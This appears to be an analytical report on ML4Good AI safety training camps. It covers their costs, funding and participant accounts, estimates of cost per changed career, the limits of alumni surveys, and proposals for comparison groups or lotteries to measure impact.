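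The European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, held in East Sussex in September 2026, took the idea to people who already influenced how companies use AI. The participants came from 12 jurisdictions and included law-firm and in-house lawyers. Hernandez, who co-led the seminar, writes that the programme ran from training and evaluations to agents and safeguards. The organisers tied each stage to questions from the participants' jobs, such as what to buy, how to assess its risks, and where a supplier's safety claims fail.

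Hernandez's case for this audience is that policy officials cannot make AI law work alone. Europe is a huge market, and people inside companies can demand stricter contracts and examine their suppliers more closely if they understand the technology well enough to know what to ask for. This is plausible for large buyers. A small firm has little bargaining power against a leading AI company, however well its lawyer understands evaluations, and would have to rely on regulators or join with other customers. Even a large buyer can enforce a safety clause only if it can find out whether the supplier is complying.

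## Judging what a camp achieves and what it costs

An average ML4Good camp cost about €30,000 in 2025, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. Whether the money was well spent depends mainly on how many of them went into AI safety because of the camp, which is much harder to establish than the cost.

### What a camp costs

Oliveira gave Gaspar the average and an example from each end of the range.

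| Camp | Cost | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | €30,000 | About 20 | €1,500 |
| Low example, eight days | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| High example | €40,000 | 26 | €1,540 |

ML4Good had planned the €40,000 camp for 30 people. If all 30 had attended, it would have cost €1,330 per person, about €200 less. The largest expense is staff, including teachers, two to four teaching assistants and sometimes a chef, followed by the venue. Oliveira thought two experienced assistants could be enough for 20 participants but two new ones would struggle, so ML4Good can save money on assistants only where it already has experienced ones.

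Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 (about €135,000) in January 2025. That would pay for four and a half average camps, but ML4Good planned twelve that year, at a direct cost of about €360,000. The grant page does not list the camps the grant paid for. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years. Segerie's CV (2026) also describes ML4Good as funded by the European Commission.

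Costs varied widely around this average between countries and years. Open Philanthropy also gave £82,300 for two UK camps, or about €48,000 each, which is above the €40,000 Oliveira gave as the high end. The UK organisers may have spent less than the full grant, or used some of it for work outside the camps. The first French camps cost about €900 per participant, much less than the 2025 camps. This is probably partly because EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and only four employees at the time.

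Oliveira's figures seem to cover only the camp itself. ML4Good also had two full-time staff, who worked across twelve camps. If together they cost €100,000 a year (a guess, because Oliveira did not disclose the annual budget), they added about €8,300 to the cost of each camp. Participants paid for any travel that ML4Good's support did not cover.

Participants also gave up their time. Each of the three 2025 camps spanned seven weekdays, so a professional who could have earned €200 a day gave up €1,400, almost as much as ML4Good spent on each participant. For 20 such professionals, the total is €28,000. Students usually lose less pay, so ML4Good's shift towards professionals has probably raised the real cost of a camp by more than the camp's budget shows.

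### The cost of one changed career

A changed career here means that a participant does AI safety work they would not have done without the camp. The cost per changed career is the cost of the camp divided by the number of changed careers.

| Careers changed | Camp budget only (€30,000) | With core staff and professionals' time (about €66,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One in every three camps | €90,000 | €198,000 |
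| One per camp | €30,000 | €66,000 |
| Two per camp | €15,000 | €33,000 |
| Four per camp | €7,500 | €16,500 |

The most optimistic published estimate comes from Dana and colleagues, who ran the first camps. They estimated that two French camps had added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people to AI safety, or 3.7 per camp. At 2025 prices, that would cost about €8,100 per full-time person. But this counts the time they expected participants to spend on AI safety "in the coming months", and some of that time will not have led to a career.

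Other programmes have produced lower estimates. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates of an AI safety course, 37% of the cohort, were working roughly full-time in the field by 2024. Eighteen of them already were when the course began, and BlueDot estimated that only 20, or 6% of the cohort, would not be doing so without the course. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, a separate and longer research programme, estimated that 5–10% of participants became researchers because of it, according to Longterm Wiki. At those rates, an ML4Good camp of 20 would change one or two careers, at a cost of €15,000 to €30,000 per career.

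Neither estimate is clearly the better guide. Ten days of living with other participants may influence people more than a weekly course does, and ML4Good selects for motivation. But a camp is short, and the French organisers judged their own work soon after doing it. One to four changed careers per camp is plausible only in the sense that nothing published rules it out, and the true number could be lower.

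Even €30,000 is less than many AI safety organisations pay a researcher for a year, so a funder who thinks the field needs more people could reasonably support a camp that changes only one career. The argument is weaker if the field is short of jobs. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), points out that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. She cites a review which found that the field mainly lacks senior mentors, experienced operators and grant-makers, while research programmes were set to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If that is right, recruiting a mid-career manager may be worth more than recruiting another junior researcher.

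### What participants said

No participant appears to have published a detailed account of the 2025 round. The commenter who attended an unnamed French camp that year reported leaving with many contacts and a step-by-step plan, which they had lacked before. *ML4Good*, a short and favourable account of an eleven-day camp, gives neither a date nor a place. The accounts from 2024 and from Singapore in 2025 are more detailed.

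Most of these writers valued the people and the sense of direction more than the machine learning. Two participants in the March 2024 UK camp came away much more interested in governance. One had assumed their background was too technical for it, and the other had hoped to work on interpretability but now thought governance, strategy or field-building would probably suit them better. *Reflections on ML4Good*, about a camp in Germany, ranks the chance to think about one's own plans as the most valuable part, followed by the friendships. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* is by a participant who had doubted whether to enter the field and learned that it was possible to start without an advanced degree.

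One of the March participants found the evening sessions less productive and advised others to keep a day or two free to recover. The other wrote that many participants, perhaps most, struggled emotionally during the camp, often with impostor syndrome. Participants also disagreed about how technical the camps should be, and ML4Good could hardly satisfy both sides with a single timetable. A participant in the September 2024 UK camp found some technical sessions too advanced for part of the group and suggested parallel lectures at two levels. The German participant thought there were too many feedback forms and repeatedly used them to ask for more technical content.

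The same German participant wrote that nobody becomes "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety in ten days. A participant in the 2026 governance camp was similarly modest in *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*. ML4Good was mainly trying to get people started, so this is not much of a criticism. It also means that one can learn little about the camp from a participant's later skill without knowing what they did in the following year.

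All of these writers recommended the camp, but people who enjoyed it are more likely to write about it. The September account came out of a writing group formed at the camp, and the Singapore writer thanked people involved in the camp for feedback on the draft. Most of the accounts were also written soon after the camp, when it is easy to believe in a new plan.

Even a participant's honest account cannot settle what a camp caused. One March participant had taken an AI safety course in 2022, come away defeatist and dropped the subject. In 2023, probably because of the excitement around ChatGPT, they regained their motivation and began studying in their spare time, but progress was slow. After the camp, which they called the "step-change" they had needed, they applied for a job in the field. The camp may have made the difference, but their motivation had returned earlier and was the reason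 they applied to the camp. ML4Good's interviews favour applicants with firm plans, so many other participants are likely to have been motivated before they attended.

The accounts do support a more limited case. Several independent writers from different camps agree that ML4Good gave people from varied backgrounds a broad view of the field, useful contacts and some idea of what to do next. This cost about €150 per person per day. Even if the camp only brings people into the field sooner, that has value. Four participants who each start six months earlier add two years of work, at a cost of €15,000 per added year.

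### ML4Good's claims about its results

Oliveira's statement that camps were the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety is based on weak evidence, because EffiSciences ran few events of each kind and estimated their effects itself. The count of highly involved people also omits a one-day course that reached 45 students over three sessions and cost only €100 for food. Dana and colleagues thought the course was an efficient way to learn and a good filter for the camps. If someone attends the course and then a camp, crediting only the camp makes the course look useless.

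Camps also accounted for only about a third of the total effect that EffiSciences claimed (7.4 of 23 full-time equivalents), and the cost per participant had risen by two-thirds by 2025. Camps may still have been the best option, but the 2023 figures cannot show that this was true in 2025, or that camps were better than a well-run online course.

The second claim, made in ML4Good's spring 2026 announcement, is that alumni went on to two public bodies, the European Commission and Britain's AI Safety Institute, and to CeSIA, MATS, the Centre for Human-Compatible AI and Safer AI. The announcement gave no names, numbers or dates. The list could account for only six people, while by CeSIA's count ML4Good reaches about 250 students a year. Segerie founded ML4Good and directs CeSIA, so a job there is weaker evidence that other employers want alumni. MATS is a research fellowship, and joining it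 usually means further training. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* reports that many participants applied to programmes like MATS after the camp, but not how many got in.

ML4Good has since published an impact assessment that it had earlier used in a funding application. It wrote that it was prompted to do so by Thomas-Walters's audit of 17 other AI safety talent programmes, in a comment under the audit. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 had published a comparison group, two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. ML4Good says its assessment includes a survey response rate, an adjustment for alumni who did not respond, a full cost per outcome, and caveats. It chose its measures of success before surveying alumni, but not before running the camps.

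That would put it ahead of most programmes in the audit, and the assessment is a better source on costs than the rough sums above. But ML4Good acknowledged that it had no comparison group, so its cost per outcome still depends on a judgement about what alumni would have done otherwise.

### What alumni surveys leave open

MATS has published one of the more open alumni surveys, though it is limited because more than half of the alumni did not respond. In 2024, MATS received answers from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of these respondents, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently.

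A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, 85 of whom did not answer. The true share working in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. People with good news are more likely to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyses a later survey of 123 alumni, warns that its respondents lean heavily towards the engaged and successful.

Public profiles can fill many of these gaps. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found, provisionally, that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. But even a complete count would not show what the fellowships caused. In the MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" can mean very little. Thirty percent of alumni would have taken part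 without a stipend, which suggests that some were determined enough to find another way into the field.

### Following applicants who did not get in

ML4Good could use the applicants it rejects as a rough comparison group. It interviews about 40 people for each camp and turns down about half, and it could look up all 40 eighteen months later. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety as the main outcome, since it can usually be checked on LinkedIn without a survey. ML4Good would need a legal basis for using old applications this way, such as fresh consent. It should also publish its definitions in advance and have someone who doesn't know who attended classify the jobs.

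Suppose that 8 of the 20 participants and 4 of the 20 rejected applicants were working in AI safety by then. A simple estimate would be that the camp changed four careers, at €7,500 each. But with so few people, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. If the percentages were the same over twelve camps, with 240 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be roughly 12 to 28 percentage points, or €5,400 to €12,500 per changed career.

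A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If camps raised the share from 20% to 25%, each camp would change one career, which might well justify its cost. A study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase. At twelve camps a year, ML4Good would need more than four years to enrol that many participants, which is one reason Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data.

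The comparison would also favour the camps, because interviewers choose the applicants with the strongest plans. Comparing only applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out reduces this bias, but it leaves fewer people to study and excludes the strongest applicants. A commenter who works with ML4Good wrote that the programme is run mostly for the best three participants in a camp of fifteen, who may often achieve more than the other twelve. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar point that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and a study of borderline applicants cannot show how much a camp helps the strongest ones.

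A lottery would deal with the selection problem more directly. ML4Good could admit its ten strongest candidates as usual and fill the other ten places at random from the next twenty, telling everyone beforehand. Athey and Palikot (2022) ran randomised evaluations of two programmes that help women in Poland move into technology jobs. One of the programmes cost about $15 per person.

Some commenters under the audit thought it unfair to allocate places at an important programme by lottery. The objection is weaker for borderline candidates, whom interviewers can barely tell apart after 15 minutes. ML4Good said in the same discussion that it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort, but it has not announced a lottery.
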